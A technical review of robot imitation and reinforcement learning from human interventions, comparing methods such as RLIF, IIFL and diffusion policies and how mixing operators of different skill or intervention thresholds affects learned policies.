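*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The robot's last step before a takeover earns a reward of −1 and every other step earns 0, so training favours behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers. Luo and colleagues argue that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has noticed a problem, but a car that copied the braking would not learn to avoid the situation.

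In simulation, RLIF could far outperform the operator who supervised it. One simulated operator reached only about 20% of a reference score when making a two-legged robot walk. Under that operator's supervision, RLIF reached 103% of the reference score, while HG-DAgger reached 12%. On a real robot arm supervised by a human, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

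The simulated operators acted poorly, but they decided when to intervene using a separate, near-optimal estimate of each action's value. When Luo and colleagues gave the weak walking operator a less accurate estimate, the robot's score fell from 103% to 67%, and with the least accurate estimate it fell to 34%. The HG-DAgger comparison timed interventions by how far the robot's action differed from the operator's, so the gap between 103% and 12% is not due to the learning method alone.

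The timing model contains a takeover threshold, δ. The operator usually intervenes if their own action is worth more than the robot's by at least δ. In the experiments, Luo and colleagues used a relative version, in which the operator stepped in 95% of the time when the robot's action was worth less than 97% of their own. These simulated operators were therefore cautious, and the published tests vary how well they judged, not how much they tolerated. The theoretical analysis does include the threshold. It bounds the learned policy's shortfall by the shortfall of the better of two policies, the operator's own or the one behind the operator's judgement, plus

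δ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)

ε is the largest average rate at which the learned policy disagrees with either of those two policies, and γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 100 × δ × ε, so doubling the operator's tolerance doubles the term if ε stays the same. The guarantee describes the worst case and covers only one δ, so it doesn't apply directly to a mixed group.

In the constructed example, each approach leads to an average of 1 takeover under the cautious operator and 0.4 under the permissive one. If the two share the work equally, the combined average is 0.7. If a permissive operator covers nine shifts out of ten, it drops to 0.46. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so the penalty depends partly on which operators are on shift.

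How much this matters depends on which other routes the robot can take. If it can hang the mug without risk ever reaching 0.3, that route incurs no penalty under either operator, and reinforcement learning will train the robot to take it, even if it is slower. The robot then effectively learns to meet the strictest operator's standard. If every route involves some risk, the route it learns can depend on the share of shifts each operator works.

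RLIF handles mistakes made long before a late takeover better than a fixed window does, because reinforcement learning passes part of the takeover's −1 penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.99, a mistake 30 steps before a takeover that is certain to happen still receives about 74% of the penalty. Early takeovers remain a problem because an unnecessary takeover receives the same penalty as a necessary one.

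Teegavarapu and colleagues take almost the opposite approach in Q-OIL, which adds a bonus to the human's steps instead of penalising the robot's last one. A single value function would pass this bonus back to the steps before the takeover and so reward the robot for getting into trouble. They therefore train a second value function on the task reward alone and use it to estimate what follows each step, which keeps the bonus with the human's actions. Cautious operators would still guide exploration more, since they intervene more often. But the bonus has less influence as interventions become rare, so in principle an operator's threshold for intervening should affect how fast the robot learns more than its final behaviour. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a measure of task success.

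### Experiments that vary only the timing

A brief search of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that varies only the takeover threshold and then merges the resulting data. The closest studies vary the takeover timing and train a separate policy for each setting.

Spencer and colleagues tested a simulated driver at five intervention thresholds while keeping its corrections the same. The strictest and most lenient thresholds both led to worse policies than the middle of the range. The strictest driver used more human-controlled steps and kept the car from reaching varied states, while the most lenient one intervened too rarely for the policy to learn much.

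*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of expert takeovers affects a modern vision-language-action model. The simulated robot had to open a drawer and handle an object in an unfamiliar position. A scripted expert took over at one of six fixed moments and kept control until the task was finished. Every policy trained on the same number of expert actions. Success rose from 42% when the expert took over immediately to 78% when it waited until step 80. With immediate takeovers, much of the expert data showed movements that the robot could already perform.

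Policies trained on corrections that began only after a failure often did worse than policies trained on complete demonstrations. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, which used a rule in place of a human operator, this happened in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, even though both kinds of training data contained the same number of actions. On a real robot plugging in a cable, however, an operator's late corrections beat complete demonstrations, and better-timed corrections beat both.

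Zhao and colleagues also use the expert's first actions to judge whether each takeover came at the right time. A takeover counts as late if the expert reverses the robot's last movement, and as early if the expert doesn't reverse it and does what the policy would have done. This test doesn't distinguish between a robot in trouble and an operator who dislikes what the robot is doing. In the constructed example, the cautious operator backs up a robot that was moving forward, so even a takeover at 0.3 would count as late.

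These results suggest that timing alone can change success by tens of percentage points, but they don't show what happens in a merged dataset. Merged data might produce a better policy than either operator's data alone because it contains both early prevention and late recovery, or a worse one because the labels contradict each other. Spencer and colleagues' simulated driver would be enough for a first test. An engineer could train one policy on 100 runs with a strict threshold, another on 100 runs with a lenient one, and a third on 50 of each, with the number of human-controlled steps held equal. If the third policy did worse than both others, contradictory labels would be the most likely cause, since only the driver's threshold would have varied.

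## What do robot benchmarks show about mixing demonstrators of unequal skill?

Few published experiments pool interventions from different people, but several pool full demonstrations. In a full demonstration, one person controls the robot for the whole task, without taking over from a policy. Researchers can therefore use these data to study the effects of differences in skill or preferred solution, but not in takeover threshold.

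Much of this work uses robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), a year after their work on Intervention Weighted Regression.

### Six people in three groups

The demonstrators moved simulated robot arms with a smartphone while watching a video stream in a web browser. Four tasks have data from both a single expert and a mixed group. In Lift, the robot raises a cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms together move a hammer.

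| Training data | People | Demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient-human | 1 | 200 |
| Multi-human, complete | 6 | 300 |
| Worse, okay or better group alone | 2 | 100 |
| Two groups mixed | 4 | 200 |

Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The two in the "better" group were experienced, the two in the "okay" group adequate and the two in the "worse" group inexperienced. Later papers sometimes mistake the three groups for three operators, perhaps because the Stanford AI Lab summary of the project shows videos of one person from each group.

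Transport is an exception because it needs a separate operator for each arm. Its multi-human dataset has 50 demonstrations from each of six operator pairings, such as a better operator with a worse one. Two experts recorded the proficient version, which is listed in the paper as having 200 demonstrations in one place and 300 in another.

The labels describe the demonstrators' experience. Mandlekar and colleagues use the length of a demonstration as a proxy for its quality. The robot takes 20 steps per second, so the better group needed about 7 seconds for the Can task and the worse group about 15.

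| Mean length in steps | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 72 | 143 | 185 |
| Okay | 94 | 181 | 265 |
| Worse | 145 | 304 | 357 |

Individual demonstrations vary widely in length around the averages. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) uses a sample of 40 Can demonstrations, half from the best pool and half from the worst, ranging from 98 to 1,050 steps.

A demonstration can be long for several reasons, including missed grasps, detours and slow movement. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, found that pauses explain little of the gap on Square. Even in demonstrations with only one grasp, the worse group took 1.74 times as long from the grasp to the goal. A slow demonstration can still be correct, so a policy that copies it may succeed late rather than fail.

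### The 2021 scores

The table below covers four of the six algorithms that Mandlekar and colleagues tested. Plain behaviour cloning uses only the current observation, while the recurrent version also uses a short history of past ones. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning methods, which estimate the value of actions from a fixed dataset without collecting new data.

| Task and data | Plain cloning | Recurrent cloning | BCQ | CQL |
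|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, one expert | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Can, six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Square, one expert | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Square, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Transport, expert pair | 17.3% | 71.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Transport, six pairings | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

On Lift, every method except CQL reached 100% with either dataset. On the harder tasks, the mixed dataset usually gave lower scores despite containing more demonstrations.

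These numbers are averages over three training runs, using only the best version of the policy saved during each run, which raises every method's score. For recurrent cloning on the expert's Square data, the final version succeeded 74.0% of the time, ten points below the best one. Differences of a few points therefore mean little.

### Better data or more data?

The Square results by group show how quality trades against quantity:

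| Square training data | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Recurrent cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% | 22.0% |
| All six people | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% |

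Whether the weaker demonstrators' data helped depended on the learning algorithm. Adding their 200 demonstrations to the better group's 100 would raise the score by 12 points with recurrent cloning, but lower it by 6 with plain cloning and by 18 with BCQ.

Demonstration quality still mattered for recurrent cloning. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on 150 demonstrations sampled evenly from all six people, it reached 60.7%, less than with 100 from the better group. The full mixture of 300 gave better results than the better group's data only because it was three times as large. The single expert's 200 demonstrations gave 84.0%, more than the full mixture did.

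Adding weaker data helps less reliably when the policy works from camera images instead of exact object positions. With images, adding the worse group's demonstrations to the better group's slightly lowered the success rate of recurrent cloning, from 60.0% to 57.3% on Square and from 96.0% to 92.7% on Can, though both drops are small enough to be chance. Combining demonstrations from all six people still gave 76.7% on Square. On Transport, 50 demonstrations from the better pair gave 39.3% with images, almost as much as the 42.0% from all 300. With exact positions, those 50 gave 18.7%, while all 300 gave 65.3%.

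### Why memory may help

The recurrent policy carries information forward for only ten steps, or half a second. Mandlekar and colleagues expected this memory to help because a person's next action depends on what they have just done and the device in their hand, as well as on the current view.

Memory may also help a policy learn from mixed data. Suppose one demonstrator is lowering the nut onto the rod, while another has missed and is lifting it to try again. When the nut is just above the rod, the positions are the same in both cases, but the last half second shows which movement is under way, so a policy with memory can continue it. A policy without memory may alternate between lowering and lifting because it has to choose again at every step.

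Both kinds of cloning could output a mixture of up to five actions, so that ability doesn't explain the gap between them. But when Mandlekar and colleagues limited the recurrent policy to a single action per state, its success rate on Square fell from 78.0% to 58.0% with the multi-human data and only from 84.0% to 82.0% with the expert's data.

If memory mainly resolves conflicts between demonstrators, it should help more with mixed data than with one expert's data. It did on Square, where it added 25 points with mixed data and 5 with the expert's. On Transport it added 54 points with either, so the benefit there seems to come from the task. Giving the recurrent policy the speed of the robot's hand and gripper cut its success on multi-human Square to 16.0%, a drop that Mandlekar and colleagues suspect came from overfitting.

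### Why offline reinforcement learning did badly

BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, did worse than plain cloning on human data. It did better on data from partly trained robot policies, where its success rate on Lift was 91.3%, compared with 65.3% for cloning. Offline reinforcement learning ought to suit data of unequal skill, because it can in principle work out which recorded actions were better.

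BCQ did far worse than plain cloning on multi-human Can because of its value estimates. Mandlekar and colleagues gave both methods the same model for proposing actions, so the methods differed only in how they chose among the proposals. Plain cloning picked one at random and reached 86.0%, while BCQ picked the one with the highest estimated value and reached 12.0%.

One reason may be that all the multi-human demonstrations succeed, as *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) also notes. Every run ends with the same reward, so only the timing of the reward distinguishes skilled from clumsy behaviour. But including clear failures didn't solve the problem in a further test, where one person recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions on Can. BCQ reached 44.7% and recurrent cloning 70.0%, although recurrent cloning is nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations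 alone.

These scores are for the 2021 versions of two algorithms, BCQ and CQL. Researchers still test new offline methods, including *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), on the multi-human data, so the 2021 scores aren't enough to judge offline methods today.

### Newer policies on the same data

Many recent studies use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) trained diffusion policies on the complete multi-human data. They succeeded in 87% of Square trials, whether they were given exact positions or images. In 2021, recurrent cloning succeeded in 78.0% with positions and 76.7% with images. The results aren't directly comparable, because Sojib and colleagues allowed 40 seconds per trial instead of 25.

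Keeping only the half of the data with the highest skill labels made little difference on Square. Success went from 87% to 85% with positions and from 87% to 90% with images, so the gain in quality roughly cancelled the loss in quantity.

Modern policies can still fail often when trained on poor data. Sojib and colleagues also used 300 demonstrations per task from 15 novices. These demonstrations are longer than robomimic's and contain more trial and error. The diffusion policies succeeded in 31% of Can trials and 44% of Square trials when given exact positions, but in only 5% and 21% when given images, even though the time limit for each trial was at least a minute.

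The balance also varies by task. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that about 15% of the multi-human data was enough for the best results on Lift. Removing almost any demonstration worsened results on Square, but leaving some out improved results on Transport.

### The cost of mixing

Mixed data do worse partly because of the mixing itself, as well as because their average quality is lower. Guo and colleagues separated the two effects by working out how many of the worse group's demonstrations are needed to replace one from the better group. They trained recurrent policies on sets of different sizes and compared the sizes that gave equal success.

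On Square, with robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds, it took about 62 demonstrations from the worse group to match 40 from the better group, a ratio of 1.55. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Policies trained on 100 worse demonstrations were often just slow. The extra time raised their success rate from 35% to 52%, while the rate for policies trained on 100 better demonstrations rose only from 55% to 57%. On Can, the ratio fell less, from 1.88 to 1.61.

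If each demonstration kept its value when the groups were mixed, a half-and-half set would need to be larger than an all-better set by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.55) = 1.22

The measured requirement was 13% higher than that, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%, and more time per trial didn't reduce the excess. On Can, the excess was 9%. So mixing itself raised the requirement. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, replacing half of the worse demonstrations with better ones lowered the policies' success rate from 52% to 47%.

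Each step of a demonstration is a training example, so the worse group's longer demonstrations made up 66% of the examples in a half-and-half set. This imbalance doesn't explain the excess, which was still 14% when Guo and colleagues gave every demonstration equal weight. They suggest differences in speed as a possible cause, since two people who move at different speeds demonstrate different actions for the same view.

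Demonstrations from skilled people can conflict too. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on only one of the two better demonstrators had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both. If the policy trained on both succeeded 40% of the time, a policy trained on one would succeed about 55% of the time.

Even so, adding worse demonstrations to an existing better set helped at every size tested. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped about as much as adding 18 more from the better group. This is a reason to keep weak data a team already has, but not necessarily to buy more. Worse demonstrations also take longer to record, so a Square set made up entirely of them saves money only if the worse group's hourly pay is less than a third of the better group's.

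These figures come from four people and two simulated tasks. The intervals cover only variation between training runs, so another four people could give quite different ratios.

### From demonstrations to interventions

The findings about skill and preferred solutions should partly carry over to interventions, because an operator who has taken over is also showing the robot what to do. Clumsy corrections may still be useful, and a policy may still learn poorly from two good operators who work differently. But these effects could be much larger or smaller for interventions.

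All six robomimic demonstrators controlled the robot for the whole task, so each supplied actions for every stage and never had to decide whether to accept or reject the robot's own behaviour. Robomimic therefore contains no disagreement like the one in the mug example, between backing away and letting the robot go forward.

Correction length is a poor guide to skill when operators have different thresholds for intervening. In the mug example, the two operators were equally skilled, but the cautious one needed ten steps for each correction and the permissive one needed 25. Ranking them by length, as robomimic's proxy would, puts the permissive operator in the worse group because that operator waited longer to intervene.

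The amount of data per person also means something different in correction data. Each robomimic demonstrator recorded 50 demonstrations per task because the study required it. In the mug example, the cautious operator made 100 interventions and the permissive one made 40, but both supplied 1,000 human steps. Their corrections have equal influence if an engineer weights every human step equally, but the cautious operator's have two and a half times as much influence if the engineer weights every intervention equally.

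Real interventions may also be worse than anything in robomimic, where every multi-human demonstration reached the goal. About three in ten of the interventions that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded set the robot back.

Finally, clumsy demonstrations often include recoveries, such as a second grasp after a miss, which may be one reason the worse group's data were useful. Correction data already contain many recoveries from the robot's own mistakes. Forty corrections from a weak operator might therefore be worth less than 18 better demonstrations, the value Guo and colleagues measured for the worse group's data.

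## Can a policy learn from conflicting corrections without knowing who gave them?

Ai and colleagues' log doesn't record which operator gave each correction, so a policy trained on it must handle conflicting corrections without that information. The usual solution is a policy that can represent several actions for the same state. This suits conflicts between two good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. It is less useful when one of the recorded actions is bad, or when operators disagree about whether the robot needed help.

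### Averaging at a fork

Suppose a robot reaches an obstacle where half the labels point up (+1) and half point down (−1). If the policy outputs a single action a, its average squared error is

½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1

The error is smallest at a = 0, which is neither up nor down. If every label also includes some forward movement, averaging preserves that movement and the robot drives straight into the obstacle, even though both operators' corrections were right.

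*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simple simulated maze. A scripted supervisor gave 100 demonstrations, choosing at random whether to pass above or below a block. Behaviour cloning failed in all 100 trials because it averaged the two directions to almost zero, so the robot stopped at the fork.

### Policies that keep both answers

An energy-based policy doesn't output an action directly. Its network takes a state s and a possible action a, and returns a number E(s, a), called the energy. The lower the energy, the better the action matches the recorded data:

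probability of a in state s = e^(−E(s, a)) ÷ Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. At the fork, the energy can be low for both up and down and high for everything in between.

Z(s) is too hard to compute exactly, so training compares each recorded action with a few made-up ones. Datta and colleagues use eight. Training raises the recorded action's share of the total e^(−E) across all nine actions. If all nine have the same energy, that share is 11%. If the recorded action's energy is lower by 5, it is 95%. A label pointing up can therefore lower the energy of going up while leaving the energy of going down low. To act, the robot has to search for a low-energy action.

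Diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies keep both answers in a different way. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes training a flow policy by mixing a recorded action a with random noise z as t·a + (1 − t)·z, and training a network to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. The training error is again a squared error, so the network still averages, as *MARS Policy* (2026) points out. But the policy starts from random noise, and different starting points can lead to different answers.

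For example, suppose the mixture is 0.5 halfway through (t = ½). Either the label was +1 and the noise was 0, or the label was −1 and the noise was 2. Noise near 0 is about 7.4 times as likely as noise near 2, so the label was +1 about 88% of the time, and the average direction points towards +1. If the mixture is −0.5 instead, the average direction points towards −1. When the trained policy runs, positive starting values therefore end near +1 and negative ones near −1.

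The robot also has to stick to its choice instead of switching sides from one step to the next. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) had a diffusion policy generate a sequence of actions at once, and found that carrying out eight before planning again worked best on most tasks. When their robot had to go round a T-shaped block, the policy chose left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run.

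### How IIFL decides which robot needs help

Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning (IIFL), the method of Datta and colleagues, uses energy-based policies in a fleet with more robots than people. "Implicit" means that the robot finds its action by searching the energy function. In simulation, the method works as follows:

1. Ten full demonstrations train two energy-based models, each on a different random resample of the data.
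2. As the robots work, the system measures how strongly the two models disagree about what each robot should do.
3. It assigns people first to the robots with the most disagreement, then to those that need a physical reset.
4. A person controls the robot for at least five steps, and each state and human action goes into a shared dataset.
5. Every 1,000 steps, the models train again on all the data collected so far.

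The dataset doesn't record which person supplied an action.

Earlier methods measure disagreement by training several networks and computing the variance of their chosen actions. They treat high variance as a sign that the state is unfamiliar. But if every network has learned both routes around an obstacle, one may go up and another down even in a familiar state, and the system then requests help that the robot doesn't need. Networks trained with squared error would instead tend to output the average of the two routes, so the variance would be low and the system might not request help even when the robot was about to hit the obstacle.

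IIFL instead compares the probabilities that its two models give to all actions, using a measure called Jeffreys divergence. This takes the average of log(π₁/π₂) over actions drawn from model 1, and adds the average of log(π₂/π₁) over actions drawn from model 2. For energy-based models, the terms containing Z cancel, which leaves

divergence = average of (E₂ − E₁) over model 1's actions + average of (E₁ − E₂) over model 2's actions

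An invented example with only two possible actions shows the difference between the two approaches:

| State | Model 1, up/down | Model 2, up/down | Chance that one action from each model differs | Jeffreys divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fork | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar state | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 82% | 3.5 |

Comparing single actions barely separates the two states, while the divergence is almost 90 times as large in the unfamiliar one.

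Datta and colleagues checked the measure on 1,000 states visited by a robot. Its correlation with the distance between the robot's action and the supervisor's was 0.69 with two models and 0.80 with five. The robot's policy had only one preferred action per state, so this check didn't cover forks.

Relying on ensemble variance can also lead to too few requests for help. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) trained diffusion policies with two simulated experts who turned a T-shaped block in opposite directions. The ensemble triggered requests for help in only 29% of the failed runs. With one expert, it had triggered them in all of the failed runs, but also in 89% of the successful ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the experts' different choices raised the variance in the training data, which in turn raised the threshold for requesting help. The two tests also used different alarm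 settings, so the second expert may not explain the whole change.

Their own method calculates the diffusion policy's training loss on the action the policy has just proposed. Where the training data contains several routes, this loss should be low whichever one the policy picks. With two experts, the method asked for help in every failing run, but also in 48% of the successful ones.

### Experiments with supervisors who disagree

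Datta and colleagues tested IIFL with different supervisors on two tasks. The explicit method in the table chooses actions directly and uses ensemble variance to decide which robots get help. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Cube stacking, successes | Block pushing, successes | Block pushing, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no corrections | 0.3 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Energy-based policy, no corrections | 0.0 | 20.3 | 35.3 |
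| Explicit method, with interventions | 7.0 | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| IIFL | 26.7 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

In cube stacking, ten scripted supervisors helped 100 simulated robots. The supervisors formed four groups, each gripping the cube at a different angle. IIFL achieved nearly four times as many successes as the explicit method, but the policy was frozen while the supervisors intervened, so the experiment did not test learning from corrections. IIFL's advantage came from the initial policy and from which robots the system sent supervisors to help. When the system assigned supervisors at random, there were no successes. With two groups instead of four, the gap narrowed to 17.7 successes for IIFL against 9.3 for the explicit method, and IIFL's results varied widely between runs.

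The block-pushing test did include learning from interventions, with IIFL retraining twice during each 150-step trial. Two members of the research team supervised four physical robot arms as they pushed a cube around an obstacle to the opposite side of a workspace. When both routes were equally long, one person chose clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Otherwise both chose the shorter route, so their labels conflicted only in some positions.

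Without corrections, the energy-based policy already had 20.3 successes and behaviour cloning had 2.0, which accounts for much of IIFL's lead over the explicit method. Interventions raised the energy-based score by 16 and the explicit one by 5. Some of that increase came from people doing the pushing themselves, because the count includes everything the fleet completed. Interventions didn't reduce resets for the energy-based policy. Datta and colleagues think the trials may have been too short for it to learn to avoid collisions.

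IIFL also matched or beat the explicit method on most measures in three simulated tasks where all the supervisors behaved alike. Part of its advantage with mixed supervisors may therefore be unrelated to conflicting labels.

Lee and colleagues' experiment gives a more direct estimate of how much a second solution lowers success. Their simulated experts took turns intervening, and the policy learned from these interventions and 20 initial demonstrations. With the same total amount of expert data, the policy that received exact positions succeeded 87% of the time with two experts and 96% with one. With images, the figures were 79% and 87%, a gap that could be due to chance in 100 test runs. Lee and colleagues tested only the counterclockwise expert alone, so success may have been lower with two experts because the clockwise one was a worse teacher.

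### Computing cost and newer policies

Energy-based policies are slow because they have to search for each action. On one graphics processor serving 100 robots, IIFL needed 0.49 seconds to choose the fleet's actions, 82 times as long as the explicit method. That allows about two decisions a second, while the robots in robomimic take 20 steps a second. Measuring uncertainty took another 0.99 seconds, 340 times as long as with the explicit method. A training step took 18 times as long, or 45 times as long per network, since IIFL trains two networks and the explicit method trains five. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), which introduced the type of policy that IIFL uses, listed the extra computation as a limitation.

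Energy-based policies are also hard to train. Chi and colleagues compared policies on robomimic's full demonstrations from six people. The table gives the success rate of the best saved version of each policy, followed by the average of the last ten, when the policy receives exact positions:

| Policy | Can | Square | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Recurrent cloning | 100% / 81% | 86% / 59% | 62% / 20% |
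| Diffusion (convolutional) | 100% / 96% | 97% / 82% | 68% / 46% |

The energy-based policy also scored 0% on all three tasks with expert data, so mixing data from different people wasn't the cause. Chi and colleagues attribute the failures to the made-up actions, which give a poor estimate of Z. A diffusion policy doesn't need to estimate Z, because it learns only how the log probability changes with the action, and Z is the same for every action in a given state. Their diffusion policy took about 0.1 seconds to plan a sequence of actions on a physical robot. A bug limited the robomimic tests to 22 starting positions, but it affected all the policies equally.

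The ranking was the same with corrections. In *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated teacher intervened on four tasks, and the diffusion policy averaged 87.8% success, compared with 55.9% for the energy-based one. Part of the difference is probably because the diffusion policy planned sequences of actions while the energy-based one chose single actions.

Several recent correction systems use the newer policies. *VR-DAgger* (2026) uses a diffusion policy to represent the variety in demonstrations and corrections. *BlenDAgger* (2026) also uses a diffusion policy, and *RaC* (2025) uses a flow policy.

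### Do the labels really conflict?

Diffusion and flow policies may succeed for reasons other than their ability to represent several possible actions for the same state. Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with regression policies, which give one action per state, on 28 benchmarks. When both used the same network design, flow policies did more than five percentage points better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that required high precision.

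They also sampled 64 actions from the flow policy at each state and carried out the average. If the policy had kept several distinct routes, this should have failed, as averaging does at a fork. But success fell only from 97% to 95% when pushing the T-shaped block, and from 80% to 76% when hanging a tool. At a point where going left and going right were equally good, all the sampled movements went to the same side. This is hard to reconcile with the even split that Chi and colleagues saw on the same task, though they tested a diffusion policy, not a flow policy.

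Pan and colleagues suggest that the data are too sparse for real conflicts, since two demonstrators rarely act differently on nearly identical observations. A policy can therefore learn one action for each observation and switch quickly between actions. When they constructed data with a true conflict, regression predicted an action between the two demonstrated ones, while flow learned both.

Correction data could contain more true conflicts than demonstrations do, because a shared policy may keep putting its robots in the same difficult position. Before choosing a policy that needs more compute, an engineer could check for such conflicts by finding closely matching observations in the log and comparing the human actions recorded for them.

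### When one of the answers is bad

IIFL assumes that every supervisor is optimal or nearly optimal. When some are not, a policy that accurately fits the data also learns their mistakes. If a run has five difficult points and one in ten labels at each is bad, a policy that draws actions in the recorded proportions gets through all five without a bad action only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Choosing the action with the lowest energy would avoid rare mistakes but repeat common ones, because the energy depends on what people did, not on how well it worked.

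Li and colleagues reduce the effect of bad corrections by also using the action that the robot had proposed. They accept any action within a certain distance of the human's, where

distance allowed = r × distance between the human's action and the robot's

If the robot proposes +1, the human chooses −1 and r is 0.25, actions between −1.5 and −0.5 are acceptable. The policy trains on actions it generates within this range, so it doesn't have to copy the human's action exactly. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's actions, their policy fell from 91.8% to 86.5%, while the ordinary diffusion policy fell from 87.8% to 71.1%.

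With corrections from a person, their method succeeded in 35 of 40 hard trials of fitting one block into another on a physical robot, compared with 23 for ordinary diffusion. Those corrections came from runs of their own policy, which may have given their method an advantage. Also, if an operator always approaches too low, the errors don't cancel out over many corrections the way random noise tends to.

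### Two routes, or a dispute over risk

In IIFL, the system decides when a person takes over. Datta and colleagues argue that large fleets need this because people can't watch every robot. IIFL's supervisors therefore don't apply their own takeover thresholds, so the experiments don't test the effect of mixing cautious and permissive operators. *DISEIL* (2026) lists five other methods that hand over control when a computed signal crosses a threshold.

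Operators who choose when to intervene can disagree as they did in the mug example. Between the two thresholds, the cautious operator backed the robot away and the permissive one let it go forward. Li and colleagues' method learns only from corrections, so, like HG-DAgger, it would give no weight to the permissive operator's approval there.

*RaC* leaves out the robot's own steps unless the whole run succeeds without an intervention. Under that rule, the permissive operator's 60 untouched runs would contribute 1,200 forward steps, and the cautious operator would contribute 1,000 steps back. A flow policy that reproduced these proportions would go forward about 55% of the time. Crossing the band takes 20 steps, which requires three sequences of eight steps. If the policy chose each sequence independently, the robot would cross without backing away in about 16% of approaches.

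This problem doesn't arise when there are two good routes around an obstacle. Once the robot has moved a little to the left, nearly all the labels for its new position also point left, so its later choices agree with the first. In the mug example, however, the robot can back out of the band, move forward again and face the same choice.

*MOSS* (2026) points out that even when two routes are both good, ordinary diffusion and flow policies give the engineer no control over which one the robot takes. Its method links different regions of the starting noise to different routes, so an engineer can select a route by choosing the noise. An engineer can also select a route by giving the policy the operator's identity as an extra input.

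## Does it help to tell the learner which operator acted?

An operator-conditioned policy receives the operator's identity as an extra input, alongside the camera images and joint positions. Behaviour cloning then maximises the average of

log π_θ(a | s, k)

where k is the operator behind action a in state s. It can be a name or number in the policy's written instruction, or a short list of numbers (a code) that training adjusts for each person. Contradictory labels for one state stop conflicting if they come from different people, because the policy's inputs are no longer the same.

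The engineer leaves k blank in some training examples. The policy learns from these what operators as a group do in each state, with more weight on whoever recorded more data there. When the robot works alone, the engineer can set k to a particular operator or leave it blank.

In the mug example, a robot between the two thresholds would back away (−1) if the engineer named the cautious operator and go forward (+1) if the engineer named the permissive one. With the input blank, a policy that gives one action per state would again output the compromise of +0.33. A company could name the cautious operator for glass mugs and the permissive one for plastic.

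Telling the learner which operator acted works only if the log also records who was supervising during autonomous segments. The permissive operator's only data in the band are robot steps, so if the engineer trains on human steps alone, the robot may back away whichever operator's label it is given. The cautious operator has no data above 0.7. If a robot with the cautious label drifts that far, it has to use the recovery learned from the permissive operator's data, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

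### The shirt-folding experiment

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried telling a policy which operator gave each demonstration, using a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. They used full demonstrations, not interventions, and kept only the later half of each operator's recordings, since people fold better with practice. They trained a diffusion policy, pretrained on 7,000 hours of robot data, on these demonstrations and added the operator's identity to the written instruction.

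Each test condition had ten trials, with two unfamiliar shirts and a limit of 390 seconds. The robot earned one point each for picking up the shirt, flattening it, making a proper fold, finishing the fold and placing the shirt in a corner.

| Training data | Operator named in the test | Mean score (of 5) | Completed trials | Mean time | Folds of high / medium / low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
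| All operators, no identities | none | 3.8 | 4 | 302 s | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| Operator 0 only | none | 3.3 | 2 | 369 s | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| All operators, with identities | operator 0 | 4.6 | 8 | 237 s | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| All operators, with identities | none | 4.4 | 6 | 247 s | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| All operators, with identities | operator 1 | 4.0 | 5 | 277 s | 1 / 1 / 3 |

The last three rows come from the same trained policy. Operator 0 supplied the most data, with 1,183 demonstrations averaging 59 seconds each. Operator 1 supplied 226 demonstrations averaging 205 seconds each and folded less neatly.

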